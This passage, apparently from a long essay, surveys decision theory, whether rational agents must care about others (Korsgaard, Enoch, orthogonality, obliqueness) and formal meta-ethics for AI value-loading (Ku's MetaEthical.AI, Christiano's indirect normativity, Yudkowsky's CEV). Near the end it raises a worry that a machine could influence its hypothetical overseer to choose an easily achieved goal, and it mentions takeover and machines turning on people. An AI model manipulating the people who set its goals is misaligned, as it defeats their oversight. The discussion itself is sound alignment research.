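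DiGiovanni applies this to two cases, and shares the common intuition about each. He feels that one should smoke in the smoking lesion case, because abstaining would only provide good news, and that one should cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma with a twin, because the twin is certain to do the same. But cooperating for that reason also looks like a way of producing good news. FDT avoids the conflict by identifying the person who decides with an algorithm that also runs in the twin. DiGiovanni replies that he seems to be a human being, not an algorithm. The wish to cooperate with a twin isn't an independent argument for identifying with the algorithm, though such arguments may exist.

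The same standard applies to FDT's critics. The feeling that nobody should choose the bomb is also a verdict, and it must be supported by a reason, such as the principle that an act should be judged by its consequences in the agent's actual situation. DiGiovanni accepts that a strong feeling could be a sign of a good reason that we can't yet express, but he considers it weak evidence in subjects like this one, where we rarely find out whether such feelings were right.

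Some of the disagreement may be about which question to answer. The critical essay accepts that a theory like FDT could describe which dispositions are useful to have, or how to program a machine, but argues that decision theory is about which acts are rational. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* proposes keeping FDT's recommendations but explaining them as something like cooperation with one's past self. *Decision Theory Anti-realism* denies that there is a definite fact about which theory is better, and compares the dispute to an argument about which programming language is best.

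### Copies, programmers and strangers

The choice of theory matters a great deal to an agent's copies. CDT agents defect against each other and get 1 each, while FDT agents cooperate and get 2. The choice could also matter to an AI's builders. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an AI in a Prisoner's Dilemma with its programmers, who can predict with 90 per cent accuracy whether it will cooperate. If they cooperate only when they expect it to, their moves will match the AI's 90 per cent of the time, which is enough for an FDT agent to cooperate. A CDT agent defects because its choice can't change a prediction they have already made.

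Schwarz would make an agent cooperate by changing what it wants. Even a CDT agent cooperates with its twin if it cares as much about the twin's payoff as about its own, and someone proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in would refuse to pay a blackmailer. To design a successful agent for a world like ours, Schwarz would choose a CDT agent that cares about others.

This concern could extend to anyone, whether or not they resemble the agent or can predict it. FDT and CDT give different advice only when something in the world depends on the agent's algorithm other than through the agent's own act. So a selfish FDT agent will usually treat an infant who neither reasons like it nor predicts it the same way a selfish CDT agent would.

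## Whether being rational commits an agent to caring about others

Schwarz's cooperative agent cares about others because its designer gave it that concern. The designer could leave it out if every rational agent would have it anyway. David Hume thought reason couldn't produce such a concern, because people can use reason only to work out what is true and how to get what they want. Immanuel Kant thought that a fully rational being would respect every other rational being. If Kant was right, an agent following a procedure that captured all of rationality might treat other minds well without any human values in its code.

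If rationality means only what expected utility theory requires, a short proof settles the question in Hume's favour.

### Reversing every preference

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies to any agent whose preferences among gambles satisfy four axioms. A mixture of two gambles is a gamble that leads to one of them with some probability and otherwise to the other.

- **Completeness:** the agent can compare any two gambles, and either prefers one or is indifferent.
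- **Transitivity:** if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- **Independence:** mixing A and B with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, never changes which of them it prefers.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to it as B.

If an agent satisfies these four axioms, so does a second agent with all its preferences reversed. The second agent can still compare any two gambles. If the first ranks A, B and C in that order, the second ranks them C, B, A, which is just as transitive. Mixing A and B with a third gamble doesn't change the first agent's preference between them, so it doesn't change the second's either. And a mixture that the first agent finds exactly as good as B is also exactly as good as B to the second, because reversing preferences leaves indifference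 unchanged. If *U* is the first agent's utility function, the second's is −*U*.

Suppose the first agent gives a utility of 10 to ending a famine, 4 to leaving it as it is and 0 to making it worse. A coin toss between ending the famine and making it worse is worth 5 to this agent, so it prefers the toss to leaving the famine alone. The reversed agent would most like to make the famine worse. For it, the coin toss is worth −5 and leaving the famine alone is worth −4, so it prefers leaving the famine alone to the toss.

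If an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, they still do when all of them are reversed. So if one agent prefers ending a famine to making it worse, another can prefer the opposite and satisfy the axioms equally well. The same is true of any other pair of outcomes, so the axioms can't require an agent to prefer kindness to cruelty, or the reverse. Reversed preferences also satisfy Savage's axioms, and the agent's probabilities are unchanged.

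The proof covers only what an agent wants, not what it will do to get it. A cruel agent may still keep its promises to anyone whose cooperation it needs. The proof also doesn't show that kind and cruel agents are equally common, since that depends on how agents come into existence. It applies only to axioms that treat a preference and its reverse alike. If we added a fifth axiom, that a rational agent prefers less pain to more when all else is equal, the reversed agent might fail to count as rational. But this would give the agent a value, unless someone could show that reason requires the axiom.

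Rationality may require more than consistency. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain as other people do, except that he doesn't mind pain that will come on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache next Wednesday. He has made no factual mistake, and his preferences can satisfy all four axioms. Parfit thought him irrational, because the day of the week is no reason to mind a pain less. Someone who agrees can then ask whether it is also irrational to mind a pain less because somebody else will feel it.

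### Korsgaard's argument

In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), the philosopher Christine Korsgaard tries to derive concern for others from what it takes to have reasons at all. Her argument goes roughly as follows:

1. People can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it. A desire gives a person a reason only if she endorses it on reflection.
2. To endorse some desires and reject others, she needs a description of herself that she values, such as being a mother, a doctor or a friend. Korsgaard calls this a practical identity.
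3. She could give up any particular identity, but if she gave up all of them she would have no reason to do one thing rather than another.
4. Her need for some identity or other doesn't come from being a mother or a doctor. It comes from being human, which for Korsgaard means being a reflective creature that needs reasons in order to act.
5. If she takes herself to have any reasons, she must therefore value her own humanity.

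An egoist could accept all of this, since it concerns only how a person regards herself. To extend the argument to other people, Korsgaard claims that reasons are public, just as the meanings of words are. She borrows from Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that nobody could have a language that only he could understand. Suppose a man is tormenting a stranger, who asks how he would like it if someone did the same to him. Korsgaard thinks the man would not only dislike it but resent it, and that to resent it is to think the person doing it has a reason to stop. That reason would come from the man's own humanity, so he has to admit that the stranger's humanity gives him a reason to stop.

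This is the most disputed step. Two chess players each have a reason to win, and each understands the other's reason, but neither has a reason to help the other win. In the same way, the man can admit that the stranger has a reason to value his own humanity without sharing that reason. The comparison with language shows at most that other people must be able to understand our reasons, and an egoist's reasons are easy to understand. The point about resentment is stronger, because someone who resents being tormented seems to be making a claim on his tormentor. But an agent could dislike being tormented, and do everything possible to prevent it, without resenting it.

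G. A. Cohen, in a commentary printed in the same book, raised a problem for the earlier steps. He imagined a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour and despises ordinary morality. If reflective endorsement creates obligations, this man seems obliged to commit the murders his code demands. Korsgaard accepted that his obligation is in a sense real, but she thought further reflection would show him that he had to value humanity as such and therefore give up his role. Reflection therefore rules out the murders only if the steps about humanity succeed.

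Korsgaard also argues that we have obligations to other animals, because part of what we value in ourselves is our animal nature. Animals would fare better under this argument than under Gauthier's contract. But an artificial agent has no animal nature to value, so the argument may not apply to it.

Even the first step of the argument is hard to apply to an agent that just maximises expected utility. Such an agent never asks whether to endorse its utility function. It needs only a ranking of outcomes to act, and it already has one, so it doesn't need a practical identity.

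### Agents and shmagents

Korsgaard would reply that a system like this isn't fully an agent. Her view is a form of constitutivism, which holds that some norms bind every agent because following them is part of what it is to act. Constitutivists often compare action to a game. Someone who moves chess pieces with no interest in checkmate isn't really playing chess, and someone who is playing can't sensibly ask why checkmate should matter to her.

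David Enoch answered this in his 2006 paper "Agency, Shmagency". He imagined a "shmagent", who behaves much like an agent but lacks whatever aim is supposed to be part of agency. If a philosopher tells the shmagent that his behaviour doesn't count as action, the shmagent can agree and carry on. He has no reason to care about the aims of agency unless he has a reason to be an agent, just as people who don't want to play chess have no reason to follow its rules.

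Defenders of constitutivism, such as Luca Ferrero, reply that we can't opt out of agency as we can opt out of chess. A chess player who decides to stop is still exercising her agency. Anybody who asks for a reason to be an agent is already weighing reasons, which is what agents do, so nobody can ask the question from outside agency. Enoch doesn't think this is enough, because being unable to leave a game of chess wouldn't give a man a reason to care about winning.

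How convincing the reply is depends on what "agency" includes. Perhaps nobody can ask a question without being an agent in the thin sense of pursuing some aim by some means. But the reversed agent is an agent in this sense too, so agency in this sense doesn't commit anyone to kindness. If agency also includes valuing humanity, then the reversed agent isn't an agent, but it can still predict what will happen, make plans and carry them out. It would be just as dangerous to people in a famine. A constitutivist would have to show that valuing humanity is part of every mind that can plan, and Korsgaard's argument shows this at best for minds that reflect on their desires as people do.

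### Dai's six alternatives

Constitutivism is one of many accounts of where moral norms might come from. Wei Dai's *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* arranges positions on a scale, without choosing between them. Dai doesn't discuss a procedure that starts with no values, but each position has fairly clear implications for one.

| | What might be true | What this would mean for the procedure |
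|---|---|---|
| **1** | There are facts about what everyone should value, and most advanced civilisations discover and adopt them | It could work out its own ends, if it looked for these facts and adopted what it found |
| **2** | There are such facts, but only a part of most minds finds them motivating | It would need a part like that, and any other goals it had would still influence it |
| **3** | There are no such facts, but there are facts about how to turn emotions, drives and muddled intuitions into consistent preferences | It could correctly process somebody's emotions and drives, but would have none of its own |
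| **4** | Each person can only reflect until her preferences settle, in a way that depends on her psychology | The outcome would depend on whose psychology it started from |
| **5** | Reflection doesn't settle | The outcome would also depend on accidents |
| **6** | There are no normative facts at all, even about what is rational | There would be no fact that it was the right procedure |

Dai argues for the first position by analogy. If there are facts about which decision theory to use, or about how likely different hypotheses are before any evidence comes in, there might also be facts about what to prefer. He still expects a few civilisations to go wrong and produce machines that want only paperclips. For the third position, he argues that it would be strange if there were facts about what is rational but none about how to become rational. Under the third position, unlike the fourth, someone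 could reflect until she was fully satisfied and still arrive at values that were wrong for her. The accidents in the fifth position might be as small as whether she drank coffee first, or which philosophical argument she heard first.

The sixth position would be true if, for example, no decision theory did better than all the others in every situation and nobody could say which did best overall. A reader pointed out in 2025 that Skalse's counterexample to any decision theory seems to support this.

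Only the first position gives the procedure a good chance of finding the right ends by itself. Even then, something has to connect its discovery of a moral fact to its utility function. Internalism is the view that moral knowledge motivates by itself. Yudkowsky, replying to Dai, said that we already know enough to reject it. He thinks a fact that would motivate every possible mind that learned it is an illusion, which arises when people mistake their own reaction to a fact for a property of the fact. He added that the laws of physics contain no "greater than" or "less than" signs, so any claim that one thing is better than another has to rest on somebody's values.

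Yudkowsky placed himself at 3 or 4 on Dai's terms, which count something as a moral fact only if most intelligent beings can discover it and find it at least somewhat motivating. Dai reports him as saying that there are moral facts about what every intelligence in the multiverse should value. But Yudkowsky thinks that only humans are likely to discover these facts and be moved by them, so they don't meet Dai's definition. Under either definition of moral facts, a procedure without anything human in it would be unlikely to end up caring about what humans care about.

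Dai's scale deliberately leaves out values that agents come to share through bargaining or coordination. *How does one tell apart results in ethics and decision theory?* (2025) objects that ethics and decision theory are hard to separate in practice because they often give the same results. In one of its examples, two AIs, Angel-4 and DeepSaint-2, both decide against occupying many star systems, but for different reasons. Angel-4's reason might be a trade with civilisations it will never meet, in which case its restraint would last only as long as the trade.

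### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "orthogonality thesis" for the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The reversal proof supports this for ideal agents, since for every agent that is kind there is a cruel one that reasons just as well. The word "almost" is needed because an agent whose final goal was to be stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long, and a very simple mind couldn't represent a very complicated goal.

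The orthogonality thesis is only about which goals an intelligent agent could have, so it is compatible with some goals being much more likely than others. For example, a machine trained on human writing may be much more likely to end up with humane goals than cruel ones.

Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, considers two arguments that a vastly intelligent machine must have morally adequate goals. One is that nobody can be highly intelligent without being good at moral reasoning. Dung thinks this argument rests on a misunderstanding of the orthogonality thesis. In that thesis, "intelligence" means something like skill at achieving goals, so a machine could have a great deal of it and still be hopeless at ethics. In a broader sense of the word, such a machine would be rather unintelligent, but it would still achieve its goals.

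The other argument combines internalism with moral realism, the view that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks. If both are true, a machine clever enough to discover the moral facts would be motivated by them. But internalism usually concerns people who sincerely judge that an act is wrong, and a machine could predict perfectly which acts people will call wrong, and why, without making any such judgement itself. The motive could also be weak. A person who sincerely believes that eating meat is wrong may feel some reluctance but still eat it.

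### Obliqueness

Jessica Taylor argues in *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024) that intelligence and goals are neither independent nor bound to converge. She accepts that intelligent agents can have very different goals, but rejects Yudkowsky's stronger claim, roughly that building an intelligent agent to pursue a goal involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. She also rejects what she calls the diagonality thesis, that final goals converge on a single point as intelligence increases. Her main criticism is that the formal theories of ideal agents leave too much open, including the utility function and the prior probabilities of untestable claims.

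Her case against the stronger form of orthogonality is that learning changes the concepts in which an agent's goals are stated. Suppose a machine wants as much gold as possible and understands gold to be a heavy yellow metal that never tarnishes. It then learns from chemistry that gold is the element with 79 protons in each atom. Sea water contains dissolved gold, which is neither yellow nor a lump of metal. The machine's original goal doesn't determine whether this gold counts, because the machine had no concept of an atom when it acquired the goal. It has to choose how to translate the goal into its new concepts, and it may have to choose again as it learns more.

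It is also hard to say that intelligence shapes an agent's beliefs but not its values. The example of the man betting on his wife's operation shows that an agent's choices may not determine which beliefs and which values it has.

Taylor concludes that we have less influence over the values of later minds than the orthogonality thesis suggests, because our values would have to be translated and would change in the process.

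If she is right, very intelligent agents may have stranger goals than their builders intended, but nothing in her argument implies that those goals would be kinder. A second machine that wanted as little gold in the world as possible would face the same question about sea water and could answer it the same way. To predict that learning makes agents kinder, we would need a reason why cruel goals survive translation less well than kind ones. One might be that cruelty often rests on false beliefs about its victims, which learning would correct. That seems true of much human cruelty, but the reversed agent has no false beliefs for learning to correct.

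### Free agents

Michele Campolo, who works on machine ethics, wants to build agents that revise their own goals. He thinks a machine that only carries out its designer's moral rules doesn't understand good and bad. He proposes a "free agent", which could think for itself even if its actions were restricted to answering "yes" or "no".

A free agent learns a map of its world, on which each point is a possible state and each arrow is an action that leads from one state to another. An evaluation gives every state a number, and the agent tends to move towards states with higher numbers. This much is ordinary AI, but the agent also has mental actions, with which it can copy information into a private workspace, change it, compare it with other information and store it. It learns by trial and error to combine these actions into reasoning, and the results can change the evaluation. Campolo's human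 examples are a philosopher who acts differently after studying ethics, and a believer who loses his faith and no longer values prayer.

We can write each revision as

$$f_{\text{new}} = T(f_{\text{old}}, K)$$

where *f* is the evaluation, *K* is what the agent knows and *T* is its way of reasoning about value. The designer chooses the first *f*. Campolo expects agents with different starting points to converge to some extent, but says he doesn't know how much. The more convergence he sees in experiments, the less he will worry about the starting point.

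We can test this hope by reversing the agent's first evaluation. Some ways of reasoning treat an evaluation and its reverse alike, so that *T*(−*f*, *K*) = −*T*(*f*, *K*). Removing inconsistencies can work like this, and so can finding new means to old ends. If two agents reason only in these ways, and one starts out cruel and the other kind, they will end up with opposite values. They can converge only if *T* favours some values over their opposites.

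Suppose, for instance, that whenever the agent reflects, it moves its evaluation halfway towards the average opinion of the people around it. If it first rates helping a stranger at −10 and their average rating is 6, its next ratings are −2, 2, 4 and 5, and they approach 6. In a society whose average rating was −6, its ratings would approach −6 in the same way. This agent learns its morals from the people around it, so it doesn't show that reasoning alone produces morality.

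Campolo's suggestions for what might lead an agent to think morally include empathy, language and the ability to feel pleasure and pain. An agent that feels pain has a reason to think that its own pain is bad. It would then have to take Korsgaard's disputed step from itself to others. Campolo admits that a lot depends on the environment. In a very simple one, where reasoning brings no advantage, the agent might never learn to reason and would keep its original evaluation forever.

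Campolo also appeals to history. Over the centuries, people have come to accept the equality and dignity of persons and to oppose gratuitous violence, and he doesn't think this looks like a random walk. A critic replied that people judge the past by their present values, and that if oppression had grown instead, someone could have praised people's deepening loyalty to their families, races and countries. Campolo answered that many ethicists in such a world would dispute this, and that nobody could pass off just any trend, such as rising steel production, as moral progress. Even if he is right about history, it is evidence only about minds with human brains. The critic observed that teaching psychopaths how others feel may only make them better at manipulation, which suggests that reasoning about morality has different effects on minds that start without concern for others.

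Another reader objected that the proposal only replaces the problem of finding a safe utility function with that of finding a safe process for learning one. Campolo largely accepts that a free agent could be described as maximising some fixed function, but thinks it more useful to describe its goals as changing. A third reader asked what would count as evidence about value. An agent's upbringing is some of the best evidence it has if moral truths depend on culture, but can only introduce errors if they don't. The agent or its designer therefore has to take a view on meta-ethics before the agent can interpret its moral education.

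### Whether anyone should assume an answer

People who work on AI often do take such a view, and Dai thinks they are much too confident. He said so in a comment on *Reminder: Morality is unsolved* (2025), an essay arguing that nobody has a complete and consistent moral framework that everyone can accept. According to the essay, people often disagree less about the rules than about whether they cover, for example, humans in a coma, elephants or sophisticated AIs. It recommends working on meta-ethics first and AI later.

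Dai considers meta-ethics one of the two central philosophical problems in making AI safe, along with how to do philosophy well. He thinks an AI that helps people get what they want and leaves them to work out their own values would suit people who know they might be wrong and like to think carefully, but that most people aren't like this. Their values can drift to extremes as they compete for status. He gives the example of filial piety in China, which became so exaggerated that people held up as a model someone who cut off a piece of their own flesh to make a medicinal broth for a sick parent. Dai fears that giving unreflective people enormous power could be as catastrophic as a takeover by machines, because they would use the universe to pursue what are in effect random values.

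An anti-realist who argued with Dai in the comments under the essay shares this practical fear. His slogan is that morality is "real but under-defined". He thinks moral questions have several reasonable answers and many clearly mistaken ones, such as those of a fourteen-year-old who adopts Ayn Rand's philosophy after reading one book. Impartial reasoners might agree on which act was most altruistic, and he would call their conclusion a moral fact even if some of them had no interest in doing that act.

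The two disagree about whether to settle on basic assumptions now. The anti-realist argues that people have to commit at some point, because they will never reach a conclusion while they remain uncertain about what counts as good reasoning in ethics. Dai asks why they should commit now. Better tools might one day let us find out what we would conclude if we adopted some set of assumptions and thought for a hundred years, and few of us would want people of a thousand years ago to have fixed their assumptions for good. The designer of an idealised procedure can't put off the choice in the same way, because the procedure's rules for reasoning about value, including any rule for revising those rules, have to be in place when it starts.

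Another comment on *Reminder* explains why moral realism would be a poor safeguard even if it were true. The machine would have to discover the moral truths, they would have to motivate it, and they would have to include the preservation of human life. If each of these had a probability of 0.7 given the ones before it, the probability of all three would be about 0.34. The third condition is easy to overlook, but it fails in a familiar science fiction plot where a powerful machine sets out to solve the world's problems and decides that people are the cause.

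*Why should AI be moral?* (2026) recommends that an AI be a philosopher in Plato's sense, one that regards its own wellbeing as tied to what is true, good and best for humanity. A reader replied that people who work on alignment already aim for this, because they want the machine to pursue good ends for their own sake rather than obey rules imposed from outside.

In the discussion, a challenger speaking as Thrasymachus, the character in Plato's *Republic* who holds that justice is whatever benefits the strong, asks the AI why it wants to be moral, given that its creators imposed morality on it for their own benefit. The AI could answer that this explains where the desire came from but gives no reason to drop it. People owe much of their compassion to evolution, and few stop caring about their children when they learn this. But the same answer could defend any other desire, including a cruel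 one.

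## Formal meta-ethics that computes values from minds

Even if reasoning alone can't give a machine good ends, its designers don't have to specify those ends themselves. They could instead give it a formal meta-ethics with instructions for extracting values from the brains it finds in the world and combining those values into a single ranking of outcomes.

June Ku wrote a formal meta-ethics as a computer program called MetaEthical.AI. Her *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (2019) introduces it as "AIXI for Friendliness", after Hutter's model of an ideal agent, which no computer could run. Ku likewise assumes unlimited computing power, along with a complete causal model of the world and of the adult human brains in it. A causal model lists variables and the rules by which each depends on the others, so it can be used to work out what would happen if one of them changed.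 These assumptions set aside the practical problem of scanning brains and leave the philosophical problems of what makes it true that a person values something and what that person ought to value.

### From a brain to a decision algorithm

Rosa is an invented woman who sometimes finds lost wallets. Her brain has only a few cells. One fires when she sees a wallet, another fires when somebody is watching her, and a third makes her hand the wallet in. She hands wallets in only when somebody is watching.

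Ku's program first looks for a decision algorithm that Rosa's brain implements. Let *b* be a state of her brain and *f* the rule that takes the brain from one state to the next. Let *g* be the corresponding rule for the decision algorithm, and *h* a translation from brain states into states such as "believes that somebody is watching". The translation is acceptable only if

$$h(f(b)) = g(h(b))$$

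for every *b*. We must get the same result whether we let the brain run and then translate, or translate first and then let the algorithm run. This has to hold for every input Rosa's brain could receive, including those it never will.

Many algorithms pass this test. One has a desire for the money, a little concern for the owner and a fear of being caught, and chooses the best option given these. The rivals that Armstrong and Mindermann described also pass, including one that has the opposite desires and chooses the worst option, and one that has no desires and follows a fixed rule. Ku therefore adds criteria in *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*. The algorithm should compress the brain's workings into a much shorter description, have coherent probabilities, choose sensible means to its ends, and explain as much of the brain as possible. The algorithm with the opposite desires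 doesn't choose sensible means, and the one with no desires explains very little.

Ku describes her approach as maximising charity. Unlike Lewis's charity about desires, hers doesn't require Rosa to want what the interpreter thinks she should.

The program must also work out what Rosa's thoughts are about. Ku starts with sensations, which refer only to their own occurrence. Rosa can build other concepts from these, such as "the cause of this sensation". We should attribute such a concept to her if doing so explains how her brain works better than attributing the sensation alone.

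### What Rosa would value on reflection

People also make decisions about what to value and how to decide. Ku calls these higher-order decisions, and her theory uses them to get from what Rosa wants to what Rosa ought to want.

Suppose Rosa values the money in a lost wallet at 3. She values the owner's relief at getting the wallet back at 1 if the owner is a stranger and 4 if the owner is a friend. She also has a higher-order preference to care about strangers as much as friends, though she rarely thinks about it. If she acted on this preference, she would value a stranger's relief at 4 and hand wallets in even when nobody was watching.

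Ku first tried to extract such standards from the brain and apply them directly, but came to think that brains were too messy for this. The program instead simulates all the ways Rosa's mind could continue from its present state and combines the utility functions of these continuations. A continuation counts for more if it satisfies Rosa's higher-order standards, is likely, and is still recognisably Rosa. The last condition excludes what Ku calls distortions, changes in value that don't come from applying Rosa's own standards.

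Here are three continuations with invented scores. For simplicity, the weight is the product of the scores.

| Continuation | Meets her standards | Still Rosa | Likelihood | Weight | Value of returning minus keeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **She reflects and cares about strangers as much as friends** | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.243 | 4 − 3 = 1 |
| **She never thinks about it** | 0.1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.060 | 1 − 3 = −2 |
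| **An injury leaves her caring only about money** | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0 − 5 = −5 |

The weighted total is 0.243 − 0.12 − 0.005 = 0.118, so Rosa's "rational utility function" favours returning the wallet. If we weighted the continuations by likelihood alone, the total would be −1.4 and the function would favour keeping the wallet.

The program then replaces Rosa's concepts with the things they refer to. If she thinks a man in a red coat dropped the wallet, but it belongs to the woman behind him, her concern for "the owner" is concern for the woman. This step lets the program compare Rosa's values with those of people who use different concepts.

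### Combining people's values

The final step applies a social welfare function, a rule for combining many people's rankings into one. Ku compares the result to a centre of gravity between them.

A questioner pointed out that Ku's first version of this step ranked outcomes without measuring how much better one was than another, so it couldn't compare a middling outcome with an even chance of the best or the worst. Ku agreed, and planned to have people rank gambles instead. The questioner also pointed out that the compromise depends on how we divide the world into outcomes.

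For instance, suppose four neighbours are choosing between a library, a pool and a car park, and the rule picks the option with the best average rank. Three of them rank the library first, the pool second and the car park third. The fourth prefers the pool, then the car park, then the library. The library's average rank is 1.5 and the pool's is 1.75, so the library wins. Now suppose we list the car park as three separate outcomes, with red, white or blue lines, though nobody cares about the colour. The fourth neighbour now ranks the library fifth, so its average becomes 2 and the pool wins. Ku replied that her initial version takes the list of outcomes as given.

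### Christiano's hypothetical thinker and Yudkowsky's extrapolated humanity

*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) specified a goal that requires much less theory about minds. As *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* summarises it, we make a mathematical model of one human brain and specify an environment where it can spend centuries thinking about what is good. The machine's goal is whatever the brain decides on.

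The hypothetical thinker has unlimited computing power and can create pleasant surroundings and a community of simulated colleagues. At the end, the thinker's program outputs a number, which the machine tries to make as high as possible. The program can simulate the outside world, so the number can depend on what the machine does there. The machine has to reason about what the output would be, but it doesn't have to run any of this, much as a mathematician can estimate how many primes lie below an enormous number without listing them. Christiano thought his proposal was the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible results, but he didn't consider it an adequate way to control AI.

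In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a machine that would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had grown up further together. It would act where these extrapolated wishes agreed. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him A doesn't really help him, because he would have asked for B if he had known. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is dangerous. In fact he hates Steve, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become a better person. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition doesn't include the murder.

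The three proposals leave out any list of values, but each fixes a good deal in advance.

| | Ku | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whose minds** | Adult humans | One person, who may simulate others | Humankind |
| **How to idealise them** | Apply their own standards for revising values | Give the person time and unlimited computing power | Give people more knowledge and let them develop together |
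| **How to combine them** | A social welfare function | Whatever the person decides | Agreement, with more weight for strong and settled wishes |

### Status games and Ku's reply

Wei Dai preferred Christiano's design to Ku's because Christiano's assumes less about meta-ethics. Christiano's thinker could study the subject for centuries before choosing a theory, whereas Ku's program has one built in, and Dai wasn't convinced by it. He also doubted that people's fundamental norms determine their moral views. Those views may depend largely on the status games people are playing, and some of these games make people want to protect their views from further reflection.

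Ku agrees that status games influence what people believe. She says that her theory follows only the paths of correct reasoning and treats the rest as distortion. She thinks the games are a greater problem for Christiano's proposal, which simulates the whole person, biases included. That person might stagnate, go mad in such strange conditions or slowly turn into someone else. She wouldn't trust any human's morality with so much at stake, since even the most virtuous people in history had obvious moral flaws.

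Ku's reply works if a man refuses to reflect only because he wants to impress his friends. But "never question what my community teaches" may be one of his own higher-order standards. Following it would then not count as a distortion by her definition, and the program would give weight to continuations in which he never changes his mind. His other standards could overrule this one, but he may not have any strong enough.

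### Whether the ranking is well defined

All three proposals can be written as a function,

$$R = A\big(I(m_1, w), \dots, I(m_n, w)\big)$$

where *w* is a model of the world, the *m*'s are the minds that count, *I* is a way of idealising a mind, *A* is a way of combining the results, and *R* is a ranking of outcomes. Such a function is coherent only if it gives a definite answer and doesn't need that answer as one of its own inputs.

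Ku has gone furthest towards a definite answer, since her program leaves no step in ordinary language. She had written automated tests for about 42 per cent of its procedures, mostly the easier ones. The only part she knows to be uncomputable is Kolmogorov complexity, which she would replace with a finite approximation, but different approximations could favour different decision algorithms. The program also has to weigh its criteria, because the algorithm that compresses Rosa's brain best may not be the one that makes her most rational. The function can be well defined once somebody chooses these weights, but different weights could give Rosa different values.

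Real people may also lack the kind of preferences the function requires. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that rational agents need not obey expected utility theory, and that utility functions leave out the possibility that some values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them. If Rosa can't compare her loyalty to a friend with her duty to a stranger, a program that looks for a coherent utility function will attribute to her a comparison she never made.

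Even a complete ranking leaves some moral questions open. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, distinguish "good" and "bad", which come in degrees, from "right" and "wrong", which don't. In their example, someone can either buy a plane ticket or donate the money to Doctors Without Borders. A ranking can place the donation above the ticket without settling whether buying the ticket would be wrong. We could add a rule that anything short of the best option is wrong, but that is a demanding moral theory that many people reject.

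Christiano's function gives no answer if his thinker never finishes. One commenter on *formalizing value extrapolation*, a discussion of the proposal, thought that someone with unlimited computing power might prefer to simulate attractive companions and put off the task forever. A default answer would make the function well defined, but somebody would have to choose it.

Another commenter showed that a definition can be precise but useless to the machine. Christiano hoped that the machine could work out roughly what the thinker would say, for example that torture is bad, because we can work this out ourselves. But the definition could contain only a cryptographic hash of the brain data, a short code from which nobody can feasibly recover the original, and an instruction to find the data by trying every possibility. The number would be just as well defined, and we could still predict that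 the thinker would condemn torture, but the machine couldn't infer this from the definition alone. Christiano suggested that the machine could also learn by watching people or asking them.

Yudkowsky's function is the least definite. It depends on how unpredictable and self-contradictory people's extrapolated wishes are, and how hard those wishes would be to explain to people as they are now. He called these measures ad hoc and expected to replace them.

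### Whether it is circular

Ku defines what people ought to value as what they would value if they reasoned correctly. She avoids the most obvious circularity by counting reasoning as correct if it satisfies standards already in the person's brain. But those standards need assessing too, and she accepts that only other higher-order standards, or the same ones applied to themselves, can do this.

A person may then have more than one stable place to end up. Suppose *x* measures how much Rosa cares about strangers, from 0 for not at all to 1 for as much as about herself, and each round of reflection changes it to

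$$x_{\text{new}} = x^2(3 - 2x)$$

The process is consistent, but its result depends on where she starts. If she starts at 0.6, she moves to 0.648 and eventually approaches 1, but if she starts at 0.4, she moves to 0.352 and approaches 0. Further reflection changes nothing at 0 or 1, so an egoist and an altruist could each pass a test of self-endorsement.

Yudkowsky saw the same problem for the whole of humanity. His machine could adopt whichever method of extrapolation people would prefer, but it would need a method to find out which one that was. He wrote that "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum". He thought that different reasonable starting methods might all lead to the same final method, or to several, each of which would lead back to itself.

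The machine's own behaviour can create another circularity. In the discussion of Christiano's proposal, a commenter worried that if the hypothetical thinker predicted what the machine would do under various goals, the machine would have a reason to behave in ways that led the thinker to choose a goal that is easy to achieve. The suggested remedy was to give the thinker's program no input and not have it simulate the machine until the people inside the program know how to do so safely. Yudkowsky had a similar difficulty, because his machine would look at humanity's future to see what people would come to regret, but would also shape that future. He was still working out how to avoid an endless loop.

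These circles don't make formal meta-ethics incoherent, because a designer can fix an order of calculation and a starting point. The designer then has to defend the starting point, and the machine can't help with this before it has one.

### Which minds count

In Ku's code, the set of brains is a parameter that somebody passes to the main function. She supplies the brains of adult humans, so the total includes no rankings from infants or animals. They count only to the extent that the adults would care about them on reflection.

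Suppose three adults each gain 1 from eggs laid by ten caged hens, and each hen loses 1. If we add up everybody's interests, the total is 3 − 10 = −7. If only the adults count, they will give up the cages if each of them, after reflection, gives the hens' suffering more than a tenth of the weight they give their own gains. They might well do so. Yudkowsky mentions keeping chimpanzees in cages as something our wiser selves might recognise as a crime, and his proposal is partly meant to discover such mistakes early. But the hens' protection would still depend on the kindness of others, as Rosko's did in the contract between Bob and Jane.

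Some designers have looked for a criterion that doesn't mention morality. According to *PreDCA*, an overview of a protocol by the researcher Vanessa Kosoy, the machine would look for precursors to its existence among agents and select a group likely to contain its user. The test is factual, but helping to cause a machine doesn't give people a better claim to its help than anyone else has.

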